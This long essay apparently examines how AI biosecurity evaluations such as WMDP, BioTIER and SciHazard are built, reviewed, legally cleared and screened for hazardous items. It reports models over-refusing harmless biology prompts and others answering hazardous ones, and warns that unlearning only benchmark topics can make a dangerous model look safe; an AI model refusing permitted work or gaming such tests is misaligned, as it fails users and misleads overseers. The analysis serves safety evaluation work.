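The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is meant to get closer to the real danger. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), it covers essential knowledge for working with a set of pathogens that experts selected. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company's first openly downloadable model, adds that the experts chose them for their potential use in biological weapons. The July 2026 version has 100 questions, many of them about practical problems such as why an experiment has failed. Each question offers four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. Guessing therefore works much less often than it does in WMDP.

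SecureBio does not publish the questions. It wanted to measure abilities that matter for real misuse as well as textbook knowledge, according to its annual review, *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). SecureBio also has two less sensitive tests in the same format. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory knowledge, and the Virology Capabilities Test covers practical virology but excludes explicitly hazardous material. Reflection AI ran all three tests on thirteen open models, including its own model, Beam, and a competing model, Kimi K3.

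| Test (text-only questions) | Expert reference score | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (200) | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (107) | 21.1% | 52% | 50.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (100) | 31% | 61% | 60% |

Kimi K3 scored much higher than Beam on the general test, but the two scored about the same on the tests closer to weapons. Chance may explain part of this because the tests are short, but a safer proxy can miss this kind of difference. Beam ranked eighth of the thirteen models on the molecular biology test and first on the pathogen test, although the top five models on the pathogen test were within one point of one another, so their ranking means little. The safest of the three tests was still a correct warning in one respect, since every model beat the expert reference on both that test and the pathogen test.

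More realistic questions about dangerous subjects can be a worse measure of a model's knowledge, because models presumably refuse more often when the subject is closer to weapons. Reflection AI counted any response that did not match the correct answer as wrong, including refusals. A model that could answer a question about a dangerous pathogen but refused would therefore get the same score as one that could not answer. Testers can avoid this problem by counting refusals separately or using a version of the model without safeguards.

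The pathogen test is also only a written test. All thirteen open models scored between 48.3% and 61%, well above the expert reference, but Mueller and Donoughe say it is unclear how such scores translate into real-world risk.

### How safe a test can become

A proxy can differ from the real danger in the skill it requires as well as in its subject, and test makers can often make the skill more realistic without making the subject more dangerous. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes ProtocolQA, a set of 82 questions based on published laboratory protocols with a step changed or left out. The model reads about a disappointing result and must work out what to correct. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI used a similar approach, with three questions on each of 52 protocols, and required short written answers instead of multiple choice.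 In the sourdough test, the model might get a recipe without salt and a description of slack, sticky dough. A question like this is probably a better test of whether a model can help a struggling beginner than a question about an obscure fact about a dangerous virus.

Safer questions work less well as substitutes when the danger lies in a few particular steps. Reflection AI asked twenty people without a scientific education to spend five hours planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, half of them with Beam and half with Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans against fourteen indicators of a workable protocol. The specialists who wrote this rubric deliberately left out several key indicators to keep the rubric itself from being an information hazard. The omission has little effect on the comparison between the two models, because it applies to both groups. But it makes the scores less reliable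 for judging whether a plan would work, since a plan could get full marks without the missing steps. Seventeen of the twenty plans scored zero.

Developers' own safety work can also make a proxy misleading. If a developer removes only the most hazardous documents from a model's training data, the model may lose the hazardous knowledge but keep the proxy knowledge that WMDP tests, and its score will then overstate the danger. A worse error occurs if the developer makes a model unlearn only the topics that WMDP covers. The score will fall while knowledge of the omitted topics remains, so a dangerous model will look safe.

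The public questions cannot reveal either problem, so someone has to write hazardous questions, keep them secure and test new models on them from time to time. A published test can be fairly safe and still useful for comparing models or following a trend, but only if a more dangerous test exists to check it against. Li and colleagues used 122 such questions to check WMDP once, in 2024, on a single seven-billion-parameter model. Their result is weak evidence that WMDP is still a good proxy for the much larger models of 2026.

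## Review by experts and lawyers

Li and colleagues kept 122 biology questions out of WMDP after reviewers identified them as hazardous. How many other hazardous questions were included depends on what the reviewers were looking for and how the project combined their opinions.

### How WMDP's reviewers worked

Li and colleagues began with threat models for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and consulted outside biosecurity experts about which areas of biology to cover. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions that an attacker might run into. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. The search for sensitive information was a separate process:

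1. Experts flagged any question that they thought contained sensitive information, each using their own model of the risks.
2. The project dropped every flagged question at once.
3. Most of the experts' concerns turned out to be about biology and chemistry, so two more experts examined every question in those subjects.
4. Outside lawyers helped to assess whether publishing the set would comply with US export controls.

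When a question is dropped at the first flag, an uneasy expert does not have to persuade anyone, and nobody has to write down exactly what is dangerous about the question, which would create another hazardous document. The disadvantage is that a dropped question gets no second opinion, so nobody can tell from the flags how often two experts would have agreed.

Experts who use their own models of risk notice different problems, but a question may pass review only because its reviewer was lenient. The extra check in biology and chemistry makes that less likely, but cybersecurity questions did not get this check.

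According to the Center for AI Safety's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, the WMDP benchmark had more than 4,000 questions when it came out. It now has 3,668, but anyone who saved the first version still has the questions that were removed.

### Reviews with a different purpose

Experts can review every question in a dangerous-capability evaluation without asking whether the questions are safe to publish. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 2,400 harmful and 600 harmless questions in twelve subjects, from chemistry to law. Language models generated the harmful questions by combining a controlled substance or a destructive scenario with a stage of misuse and an obstacle an attacker would face. Experts checked that the substances and scenarios were correct and relevant, and that the obstacles were scientifically valid. Annotators then inspected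 all 3,000 questions for errors, vagueness and duplication, and the project released the full set.

These checks improve the test but don't make it safer. They may even make it more hazardous, since an attacker learns more from an accurate question about a real obstacle than from a muddled one.

Li, Xiong and colleagues defend releasing their dataset by saying that they only gathered knowledge already public on the internet. Yet their method for scoring models' answers can give a high risk rating to an answer that combines public fragments into a workable plan for the first time. This does not flatly contradict their defense, because their questions are not workable plans, but they still treat gathering public facts as a hazard in a model's answer and as a reassurance about their dataset.

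They also had a possible starting point for a hazard review. Three language models had rated the severity of every question from 1 to 5, based on official control lists and the question's apparent intent. On a sample of 360 questions, the models' joint rating matched the experts' rating 91.38% of the time and never differed from it by more than one level. Reviewers short of time could have started with the questions rated 5, although a question on a severe topic may reveal very little.

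The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, a set of 1,010 open-ended prompts, takes almost the opposite approach to WMDP: its reviewers kept questions that ordinary sources do not answer well. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten biosecurity experts divided a bacterial attack into 117 tasks. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. Reviewers cut these to 1,361 by removing questions that were incomprehensible or easy to answer without AI, merging duplicates, and setting aside questions about terrorism in general.

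The next stage produced prompts for testing a model. Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, started with over 7,000 candidates from prompt-writing, red-teaming and existing tests, and kept 1,010. They removed duplicates, did general quality control and assessed whether each prompt could reveal uplift. For example, a prompt qualified if its answer might not be online or would take hours to find.

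This is a sensible way to measure how much AI helps beyond a search engine, but it favors hazardous questions. In the sourdough test, a stuck beginner would learn from a question about a problem that no baking manual explains. A cautious reviewer might drop the question for that reason, while a reviewer following the bacterial benchmark's rule would keep it for the same reason.

As a further precaution, the project published only an outline of the attack process and reserved the ordered list of 117 tasks for vetted users, because the list could serve as a blueprint. The prompts come without an answer key. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, argue that leaving it out lowers the information hazard even though the prompts name real high-risk bacteria.

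A chatbot can supply the missing answers, though. In their own trial, they gave the prompts to an openly downloadable model, and fifteen experts rated its replies from 0 to 10. For accuracy, 62.8% of the replies scored at least 8, which meant almost completely accurate, but only 13.0% scored that high for completeness. An answer key made this way would therefore be mostly accurate but have many gaps.

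### Rules for combining reviewers' flags

Suppose a test maker has 2,000 items, of which 100 are hazardous. Each reviewer catches 70% of the hazardous items (their recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the 1,900 harmless ones (their false-positive rate). These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If one flag removes an item, *n* reviewers miss 100 × 0.3ⁿ hazardous items and remove 1,900 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) harmless ones.

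| The test maker removes an item if | Hazardous items missed | Harmless items removed |
|---|---|---|
| the only reviewer flags it | 30 | 95 |
| either of two reviewers flags it | 9 | 185 |
| any of three reviewers flags it | about 3 | 271 |
| at least two of three flag it | 22 | 14 |
| all three flag it | 66 | fewer than 1 |

Requiring all three reviewers to flag an item catches fewer hazardous items than using one reviewer. That rule publishes 66 hazardous items, because one reviewer who misses a hazard overrules the other two. A majority rule misses eight times as many hazardous items as acting on any single flag (21.6 against 2.7, before rounding).

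The cautious rule removes about 368 items, of which about 271, or nearly three-quarters, are harmless. WMDP cost a little over $50 per published question, so replacing those 271 would cost only about $15,000. The loss of test quality probably matters more, because reviewers are most likely to misjudge harmless items that closely resemble hazardous ones, and those may be the best proxies. The test maker can recover some of the value by keeping the removed items as a private held-out set, as Li and colleagues did with their 122.

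Requiring consensus can make review very strict or very lenient, depending on whether reviewers must agree to include an item or to remove it. BioTIER requires consensus approval before it includes a prompt, so a single objection can keep the prompt out. If a test maker requires consensus to remove an item, the item stays in as long as one reviewer approves of it.

Methods that work for scoring models can be dangerous for deciding what to publish. In the bacterial trial, Ackerman and colleagues took the median of the experts' ratings of each reply and discarded any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from it. If three experts rated an answer's hazard as 2, 3 and 9 out of 10, this method would discard the 9 and lower the median from 3 to 2.5. Discarding outliers did little harm in the trial, where it moved the medians by less than 2%. But the expert who gave the 9 may be the only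 one who recognised the danger, and under WMDP's rule that person's flag would have removed the item.

Ackerman and colleagues mention the Delphi method as an alternative, in which experts see one another's ratings and reasons, then rate again. This lets the person who chose 9 explain their rating, but they may also back down from it.

### When reviewers miss the same things

The figure of three missed items depends on the reviewers making unrelated mistakes. Suppose instead that all three are virologists, and that 20 of the 100 hazardous items concern engineering details that no virologist would recognise as dangerous. Each still catches 70 items, or 87.5% of the other 80. One virologist misses 30 items, two miss about 21, and three miss about 20. The third virologist therefore catches only about one more hazardous item, and may wrongly remove another 86 harmless ones.

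The same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever some items are harder to recognise than others. If each of *n* similar reviewers has a chance *r* of catching a particular item, they all miss it with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For two or more reviewers, this is a convex function of *r*, so the average probability of a miss across easy and hard items is higher than the probability at the average *r*. When reviewers have similar strengths and weaknesses, the table therefore shows the best result to expect from removing every item that any reviewer flags.

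A different kind of reviewer helps much more than another of the same kind. Replacing the third virologist with an engineer who catches 70% of every type of item would reduce the number of items the panel misses from 20 to about 6.

A shared threat model can have the same effect as shared training. If reviewers all check items against the steps in the same model, they will all approve an item that helps only with a step the model leaves out. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody who develops these tests has planned or carried out a biological attack, so test makers have to reason from past cases and may overlook unfamiliar routes. Having eight non-specialists write questions was partly an attempt to think more like real attackers, but all the writers worked from the same list of tasks.

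Comparing reviewers' flags does not reveal hazards that none of them can recognise. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. A test maker could similarly estimate the number of hazardous items from the overlap between two reviewers' flags, after removing mistaken ones. If two independent reviewers each catch 70 hazardous items and 49 are the same, the estimate is 70 × 70 ÷ 49, or 100, which is the correct total. Two of the virologists would have about 61 items in common, so the estimate would be about 80, omitting the 20 that neither can recognise. WMDP's rule of dropping items at once prevents even this estimate, unless reviewers work separately before any items are dropped.

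SciHazard had three doctoral candidates in the relevant field rate each of 173 model answers. Their agreement on overall harm was only 0.568, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed much more on whether someone could carry out the instructions (0.811) and on how much the answer added to what was already easy to find (0.768). Li, Xiong and colleagues conclude that people weigh these two factors differently when they have to give a single score.

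Another explanation is that the narrower scales had detailed definitions, while the levels of overall harm had only labels such as "moderate harm". Either way, asking test reviewers "Is this sensitive?" probably produces less consistent answers than asking what an item would let someone do and where else they could learn it. Consistent answers can still be wrong, though. The three people judging each answer had matching academic backgrounds, which may have helped them agree but would also have given them similar blind spots.

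Careful judgements are also slow, with each answer taking an average of 1.47 hours to annotate. If three reviewers each spent that long on each of 2,000 items, they would need 8,820 hours in total, or about five years of full-time work for one person. A short question should take less time than a long answer, but a reviewer who gets through hundreds of questions in a day is probably not looking up what is already public.

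### What the lawyers check

Li and colleagues' lawyers considered two sets of US regulations. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, cover military items, including chemical warfare agents and some pathogens altered to make them more effective weapons. They also control "technical data", meaning information, such as blueprints and instructions, required to design, make, operate, repair or modify these items. This excludes general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

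The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use goods, including many natural pathogens and toxins, chemicals used to make weapons, and some laboratory equipment. They also control the "technology" for these goods, which is broadly the information needed to develop, produce or use them. A test question about how infections spread is therefore unlikely to fall under these rules, but one that includes a production method for a listed toxin might.

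Both sets of rules exempt published information, but they treat new publications differently. Under the Commerce rules, unclassified technology generally counts as published once anyone can get it and pass it on freely, and posting it on a public website is enough. The State Department's rules refer to sources such as bookshops, public libraries, patents and open conferences. The department has taken the position that posting controlled data without permission does not exempt them from the rules. In 2013 it told Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation, to take down its files for a 3D-printed pistol while officials considered whether they were controlled.

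A question writer who takes a detail from a library book is therefore in a stronger legal position than one who works it out independently. Both sets of rules also exempt fundamental research, which is roughly research whose results scientists normally publish and have not agreed to keep secret. The State Department's narrower exemption applies to research at US universities and colleges.

Explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the United States can count as an export. Under the Commerce Department's export rules, a test maker may need a licence to share an unpublished item with one trusted researcher overseas, even though it would not need one to put the same item on a public website. WMDP's contributors worked at institutions in India, Australia, Japan and Israel as well as the United States, so a project like this may need legal advice before it circulates its first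 drafts, as well as before it publishes.

Nuclear questions come under a stricter law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out without seeing a classified document. Publication does not automatically declassify it, so someone writing nuclear questions cannot safely rely on a fact already being public.

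The government tested this rule in 1979, when it persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied on public sources and interviews. Officials dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule can bind private citizens. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has no section on nuclear weapons.

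Classification also makes expert review harder. An official who confirms a guess, or says it is too sensitive to print, may reveal a secret. Government specialists therefore cannot always tell a test maker why an item worries them. Bengio and colleagues note that data relevant to biological and chemical risk are often classified too.

The weapons conventions affect tests less directly. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop, produce or keep biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Both it and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbid helping anyone else to obtain the weapons they ban. Neither treaty lists forbidden information, and both bind governments, which apply them to individuals through national criminal laws. A written test question meant for defence is unlikely to breach them. A laboratory study in which people carry out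 real steps towards a weapon to see whether AI helps is riskier, and publishing a detailed account may add to the risk.

### Legal to publish and safe to publish

Suppose a country is worried about people secretly baking sourdough, and it restricts the export of oven designs but not recipes. A test item that reproduces the wiring of an obsolete oven would be illegal to export, although it would help nobody bake. The law would allow an item that explains how to revive a dying starter, which is what a secret baker needs. A lawyer would remove the first item and a baker would remove the second, so neither review can replace the other.

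Export rules leave a similar gap because their exemptions depend on whether information is public, not on how much it would help someone cause harm. A fact from an obscure journal is exempt even if few people would have found it. Legal and expert review can also differ in scope. The Center for AI Safety says that experts checked the WMDP questions one by one, while lawyers assessed the export status of WMDP "as a whole".

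US law forbids distributing instructions for weapons of mass destruction only if the person intends them to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient intends to use them that way. A careless test maker with good intentions does not break this law, even if the test helps someone else make such a weapon.

Other official approvals can also sound more reassuring than they are. An institutional review board found SciHazard's work with expert annotators exempt from full review. Such boards mainly protect the people who take part in a study, in this case annotators who might find the material distressing. The exemption is not evidence that the questions are safe to make public.

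## Automated content screening

Three people reviewing 2,000 items with great care might need about five years of combined working time, so test makers have good reason to automate some of the review. An automated screen is software that flags possibly hazardous content. It may be a keyword list, a trained classifier, a large language model, or several of these run in sequence.

### How the screens work

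A keyword list flags any text that contains a listed word or phrase. In the sourdough test, the list might include "starter", "levain" and "proofing". It would catch most baking questions, but it would also flag an article about a car's starter motor and miss a question about "the jar of bubbling flour paste on my windowsill". Keyword lists cost almost nothing to run, and a reviewer can see at once which word caused a flag. The list may itself be an attention hazard and need protecting.

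A trained classifier is a fairly small model trained on thousands of texts labelled "hazardous" or "harmless". It gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the test maker chooses the score at which a text is flagged. Lowering this threshold catches more hazardous items but also wrongly flags more harmless ones. A classifier could catch a hazardous description similar to its training examples, but it may do badly on text unlike them. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes a trial of freely available safety classifiers on 73 biology problems. The best scored 58% and the worst about 28%. Many were trained on weapons of mass destruction in general, which may explain their poor results on biological reasoning. They also blocked legitimate research and often gave the wrong reason for a flag.

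A large language model can score each item against a written rubric. For the sourdough test, the rubric might give 0 to a question that would not help a beginner, 3 to one that hints at a useful step and 5 to one that explains it. The model needs no labelled examples and can apply distinctions that no word list could capture. But it costs more per item and may give the same item a different score the second time.

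An expensive screen can be less accurate than a cheaper one. *BioFirewall* (2026) compared a trained classifier with five language models at spotting hazardous biological sequences, the strings of letters that represent genes and proteins. On 200 sequences, the classifier caught 63% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. All five language models were much less accurate overall. DeepSeek-v4-flash, for example, caught 78% of the hazardous sequences but wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones it scored. Test items written in ordinary English are very different from sequences, but some items contain sequences, and a language model is probably the wrong tool for screening those.

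The researchers also captured no answer from DeepSeek-v4-flash for 65 of the 200 sequences. Anyone who uses a language model as a screen needs a rule for missing answers. If the software records one as a score of zero, it will clear an item that no model has assessed.

### Recall, false-positive rate and precision

Three fractions describe how accurate a screen is:

Recall = hazardous items flagged ÷ all hazardous items

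False-positive rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items

Precision = hazardous items flagged ÷ all items flagged

In the earlier example, a test maker has 2,000 items, of which 100 are hazardous. A screen with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate flags 90 of the hazardous items and misses 10, and it also flags 190 of the 1,900 harmless ones. Its precision is 90 ÷ 280, or 32%. About two out of three flags are wrong, even though the screen classifies 90% of each kind of item correctly, because there are nineteen times as many harmless items as hazardous ones.

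Precision depends on the set of items as well as on the screen. If *p* is the share of items that are hazardous, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

precision = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If only 20 of the 2,000 items were hazardous, the same screen would flag 18 of them along with 198 harmless items, and its precision would fall to about 8%. A reviewer who finds that eleven in twelve flags are wrong may start to dismiss flags too quickly.

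A chain puts a cheap screen before a costly one. The second screen checks only what the first has flagged, so it cannot recover hazardous items that the first has cleared. Suppose a keyword list with 98% recall and a 40% false-positive rate flags 98 hazardous items and 760 harmless ones. If the screen from the first example then checks those 858 items and performs as well as before, it flags about 88 hazardous items and 76 harmless ones. Precision rises from 32% to 54%, but the chain misses 12 hazardous items instead of 10.

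The test maker could instead remove any item that either screen flags. This would catch almost all the harmful items but also remove about 874 harmless ones, nearly half the test.

### A filter for 400 million documents

O'Brien and colleagues, who found the shortcuts in WMDP's questions, did so as part of a larger experiment with a chain of this kind. They wanted to know whether a model that never reads about dual-use biology during training stays ignorant of it. To find out, they had to remove the relevant text from over 400 million documents, mostly web pages:

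1. A language model picked out technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on subjects close to hazardous biology, which WMDP's makers had collected.
2. The same model checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk. O'Brien and colleagues dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178.
3. A document that contained at least two of these terms went on to a trained classifier, which had learned from 198,184 labelled documents.
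4. The filter removed the document if the classifier scored any part of it above 0.0105, on a scale from 0 to 1.

That is an extremely cautious threshold. The whole process still added less than 1% to the computing needed to train the model.

In a test on labelled documents from WMDP's collection, the keyword list had 98% recall and 58% precision. Given the number of documents in the test, it must have wrongly flagged about 53% of the harmless ones. It flagged only 8.4% of all documents in the real training data, because most web pages have nothing to do with viruses. A dangerous-capability evaluation is much more like the labelled collection, since nearly all its items are about biology that sounds worrying. Such a list would therefore flag perhaps half of the evaluation's harmless items.

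O'Brien and colleagues ran a second test that included ordinary web pages, and precision fell to 44%. The list had already flagged all of these pages, so this test could reveal more false alarms but no new misses. They did not measure accuracy on the training data itself because labelling enough of it would have been too much work, but they think the false-positive rate there is probably high. Even the full chain removed a Wikipedia article about a 2020 college basketball tournament, apparently because it mentioned that COVID-19 had cut the event short.

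Adding the classifier reduces false alarms and increases misses, as in the invented chain above, but it had little effect on the finished models. On two versions of WMDP's biology questions, a model trained on unfiltered text averaged 39.7%, compared with 29.9% when the keyword list worked alone and 30.5% when the classifier reviewed its flags. Average scores on four tests of general ability were 56.1%, 55.5% and 57.4% respectively. Filtering may have a bigger effect on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters in which the effect grew with model size.

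In a blog post about the project, O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much, since removing about a tenth of the training text barely hurt their models' performance. This is good advice for training data, but filtering mistakes have different consequences for a published test. A hazardous document missed in the training data is one of hundreds of millions and may teach the model very little, whereas a hazardous item missed in a test is published online. Removing harmless items also matters more for a test, which has far fewer to spare.

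The documents that a good filter removes form a dangerous collection. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but withheld the text they had filtered out as a precaution.

### Screening 50,000 biology preprints

Biologists often post papers on bioRxiv, a public server, before peer review. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, used a keyword list and a language model to look for signs of dual-use research in 52,713 of these preprints from 2024 and 2025. They used only titles and abstracts.

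The keywords came mainly from US government policy on dual-use research and from the control list of the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls. They matched 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered kinds of research that could make a pathogen more dangerous, three covered pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and five covered how much usable technical detail the abstract gave. GPT-4.1 scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. A paper was flagged if its average score on any criterion reached 3.

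GPT-4.1 flagged 232 (23%) of the 1,000 papers, all of which had already matched the keywords. Of these, 142 reached the threshold on a pandemic criterion, 114 on a dangerous-research criterion and 53 on technical detail. Some papers did so in more than one group, but only 13 in all three. If GPT-4.1 had flagged the remaining keyword matches at the same rate, the total would have been about 550, or 1% of all the preprints.

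A flag in this study often means that a paper is about a worrying subject, not that it would give an attacker useful help. A paper meets one pandemic criterion if its research involves a pathogen that could spread widely, so a paper on a vaccine for such a pathogen could meet it. Clear indirect evidence, such as a choice of laboratory animal that suggests a certain kind of experiment, is enough for a score of 3. Sharma and colleagues say that their flags show what information is available, not that anyone could use it.

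In a check of the method, 500 random bioRxiv papers that had not matched the keywords scored 0.020 on average, and 500 random papers from a server that mostly covers other sciences scored 0.001. The papers that had matched averaged 1.16. This suggests that the language model does not give high danger scores indiscriminately, but it is a weak test of whether the keywords missed any dangerous papers. With an average of 0.020 across 17 criteria, more than 50 of the 500 bioRxiv papers could, in the extreme case, have reached the flagging threshold on one criterion. The number of flagged papers in the control group would have been more informative than the average.

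Scores also varied widely between models. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same 1,000 papers an average score of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's average. A threshold of 3 is therefore much harder to reach with gpt-oss-120b. Sharma and colleagues did no large-scale check against human experts, so it is not known whether either average is right.

GPT-4.1's scores also varied between runs. Sharma and colleagues measured the agreement between its three runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. None of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, and only eight reached 0.67. The lowest figures, 0.33 and 0.40, were for details about acquiring a dangerous agent and turning it into a weapon, which are close to what a test reviewer most needs to know. Few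 abstracts contain such details, which makes a high alpha harder to reach, but a screen with unstable scores on the most serious criteria still needs a person to check it.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that institutional biosafety committees could use their method to decide which papers experts should look at first. They also released their scored dataset. All the papers in it were already public, but someone looking for worrying research can now sort them by score.

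### Questions that only language models vetted

Some researchers have let language models approve test questions with no human check. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) tested whether removing hazardous knowledge from a model also damages harmless knowledge of closely related subjects. They needed expert-level questions close to WMDP's but safe to publish. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sorted WMDP's biology questions into 25 categories and wrote four new questions for each category. It did the same for cybersecurity.

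Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemma-4-31B-IT and GPT-5.2 itself then judged each question. They checked whether the question and answer were correct, whether answering required professional knowledge, and whether the question would give someone practical help with a malicious plan. The judges agreed that the questions met all three standards. A human expert also approved the cybersecurity questions, but no biology expert checked the biology questions because this would have taken too much of highly specialised experts' time.

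Diamant and colleagues give two reasons for trusting the biology questions anyway. First, the same process worked for cybersecurity. This is some evidence that the models can follow instructions to write safe questions, but little evidence that they know which facts in biology are dangerous. Second, GPT-5.2 has safeguards against producing hazardous material, but these are far from complete. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.2 with BioTIER in April 2026, the model failed to reliably refuse 141 of the 398 prompts.

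The judges may also be unreliable on one of the other standards. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, answered all 100 biology questions correctly, but only 69% of WMDP's. Either the questions don't need professional knowledge or their wording gives the answers away, and the judges should have flagged both problems. Easy questions are less likely to be hazardous, so the set may well be safe. But the judges' approval is poor evidence of that, because Diamant and colleagues never tested whether they would flag a set of hazardous questions.

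### Whether models recognise hazardous biology

BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test, offers broader evidence of how language models respond to hazardous biology, though only indirectly. Its 542 prompts fall into three sets:

| Set | Prompts | What it covers | Who should get an answer, according to SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrow range of topics with the highest risk | Almost nobody |
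| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless topics, some of them close to risky ones | Everyone |

The specialists who wrote the prompts varied their tone, length and directness so that a model could not do well just by refusing any prompt with an alarming word. Some prompts deliberately avoid naming any organism, so the test includes questions that a keyword list would miss.

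Between April and June 2026, Marshall and colleagues gave every prompt to 52 models ten times, each time in a new conversation without web search. Some refusals came with a marker from the developer's software. For the other replies, three small language models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for, and they agreed about 96% of the time. An answer with a warning still counted as an answer.

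The 52 models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398 hazardous prompts. Eight Claude models refused more than 90%, most of OpenAI's larger recent models refused between about 65% and 76%, and the three Mistral models refused about 10%. Only 10 prompts drew a refusal from every model in at least seven of the ten runs.

The theme that most models always answered (36 of the 52) is in the highest-risk set. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered half of the prompts on this theme. For each of the four strictest models, the theme made up 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts it answered. If such models screened a test, their misses could be heavily concentrated in one subject, and a panel of three models might unanimously approve the same dangerous items.

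Wrongful refusals were concentrated too. Most models answered more than 98% of the 144 harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 33 of them. These included 23 of the 60 prompts (38%) that Marshall and colleagues had deliberately placed close to the boundary, on subjects such as how pathogens evolve or the history of biological weapons, and 10 of the other 84 (12%). Trained classifiers can have the same difficulty. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) attributes both the misses and the false alarms of its protein classifier to proteins with an obvious use in medicine or research but a suspicious origin, such as tick saliva.

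Test makers most need a screen to be reliable near the boundary between safe and dangerous material, because proxy questions are supposed to lie just on the safe side of it. A screen may do well on biology in general and still perform little better than chance on the items in a test like WMDP.

The results also changed when Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models on 2 July, five to seven weeks after the first run, with the same prompts and scoring.

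| Model | Hazardous prompts refused in May | Refused on 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

The share of harmless prompts that each model answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* says that scores can change from one day to the next, which it takes as evidence that developers keep modifying the safeguards around their models. A test maker who relies on a commercial model could therefore screen the first half of a test under one standard and the second half under another. Running an open model on the test maker's own computers would avoid this problem, as well as the need to send unpublished hazardous items to another company.

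### Why refusing a prompt is different from flagging it

BioTIER measures whether a model answers a user's question. A test reviewer wants to know whether publishing the question would help an attacker, which depends on what the question reveals. In a country that bans a certain bread, for example, a model should refuse the request "Tell me how to bake the forbidden bread", but publishing that request would be safe because it teaches nobody anything. A long technical question that explains most of the recipe and asks for the oven temperature is much riskier to publish, even though the answer is trivial.

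Refusal also depends on company policy. Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the hazardous prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4, a model of the same generation, refused 28.1%. Sonnet 4 was probably not that much worse at recognising dangerous biology. Marshall and colleagues attribute the gap to the stricter protections that Anthropic applies to its most capable models. A model with a low refusal rate might therefore still screen items well if a test maker asked it directly whether each one was hazardous.

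A refusal may come from a separate filter, which many developers run to block requests before the model processes them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals in May all came from the model, but by July almost all came from an outside filter. Wintermute (2026) also found that such filters caused most refusals in tests of AI agents on biological research tasks. A high refusal rate may therefore reflect the filter more than the model's ability to assess a test item.

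To measure properly how well a model recognizes hazards, researchers would have to ask it to rate items with known hazard levels. It would help to match the items, as *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) does with 47 groups of three prompts that set the same kind of task but differ in biological risk. *RefusalBench* measures refusal, but the same design would show whether a screen responds to the hazard in a question or only to its style and subject.

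BioTIER still serves as a warning to test makers. It shows that the behaviour of widely used models can differ greatly from expert opinion about hazardous prompts, and that many models can share the same gap. A test maker who plans to screen with one of these models has no reason to assume that changing the instructions will close the gap.

### Ranking items and clearing them

Suppose the test maker uses both the hypothetical screen, which has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, and the human reviewers from the earlier example, who each have 70% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The figures in the table hold if people and software make unrelated mistakes and the test maker removes every item that any reviewer flags.

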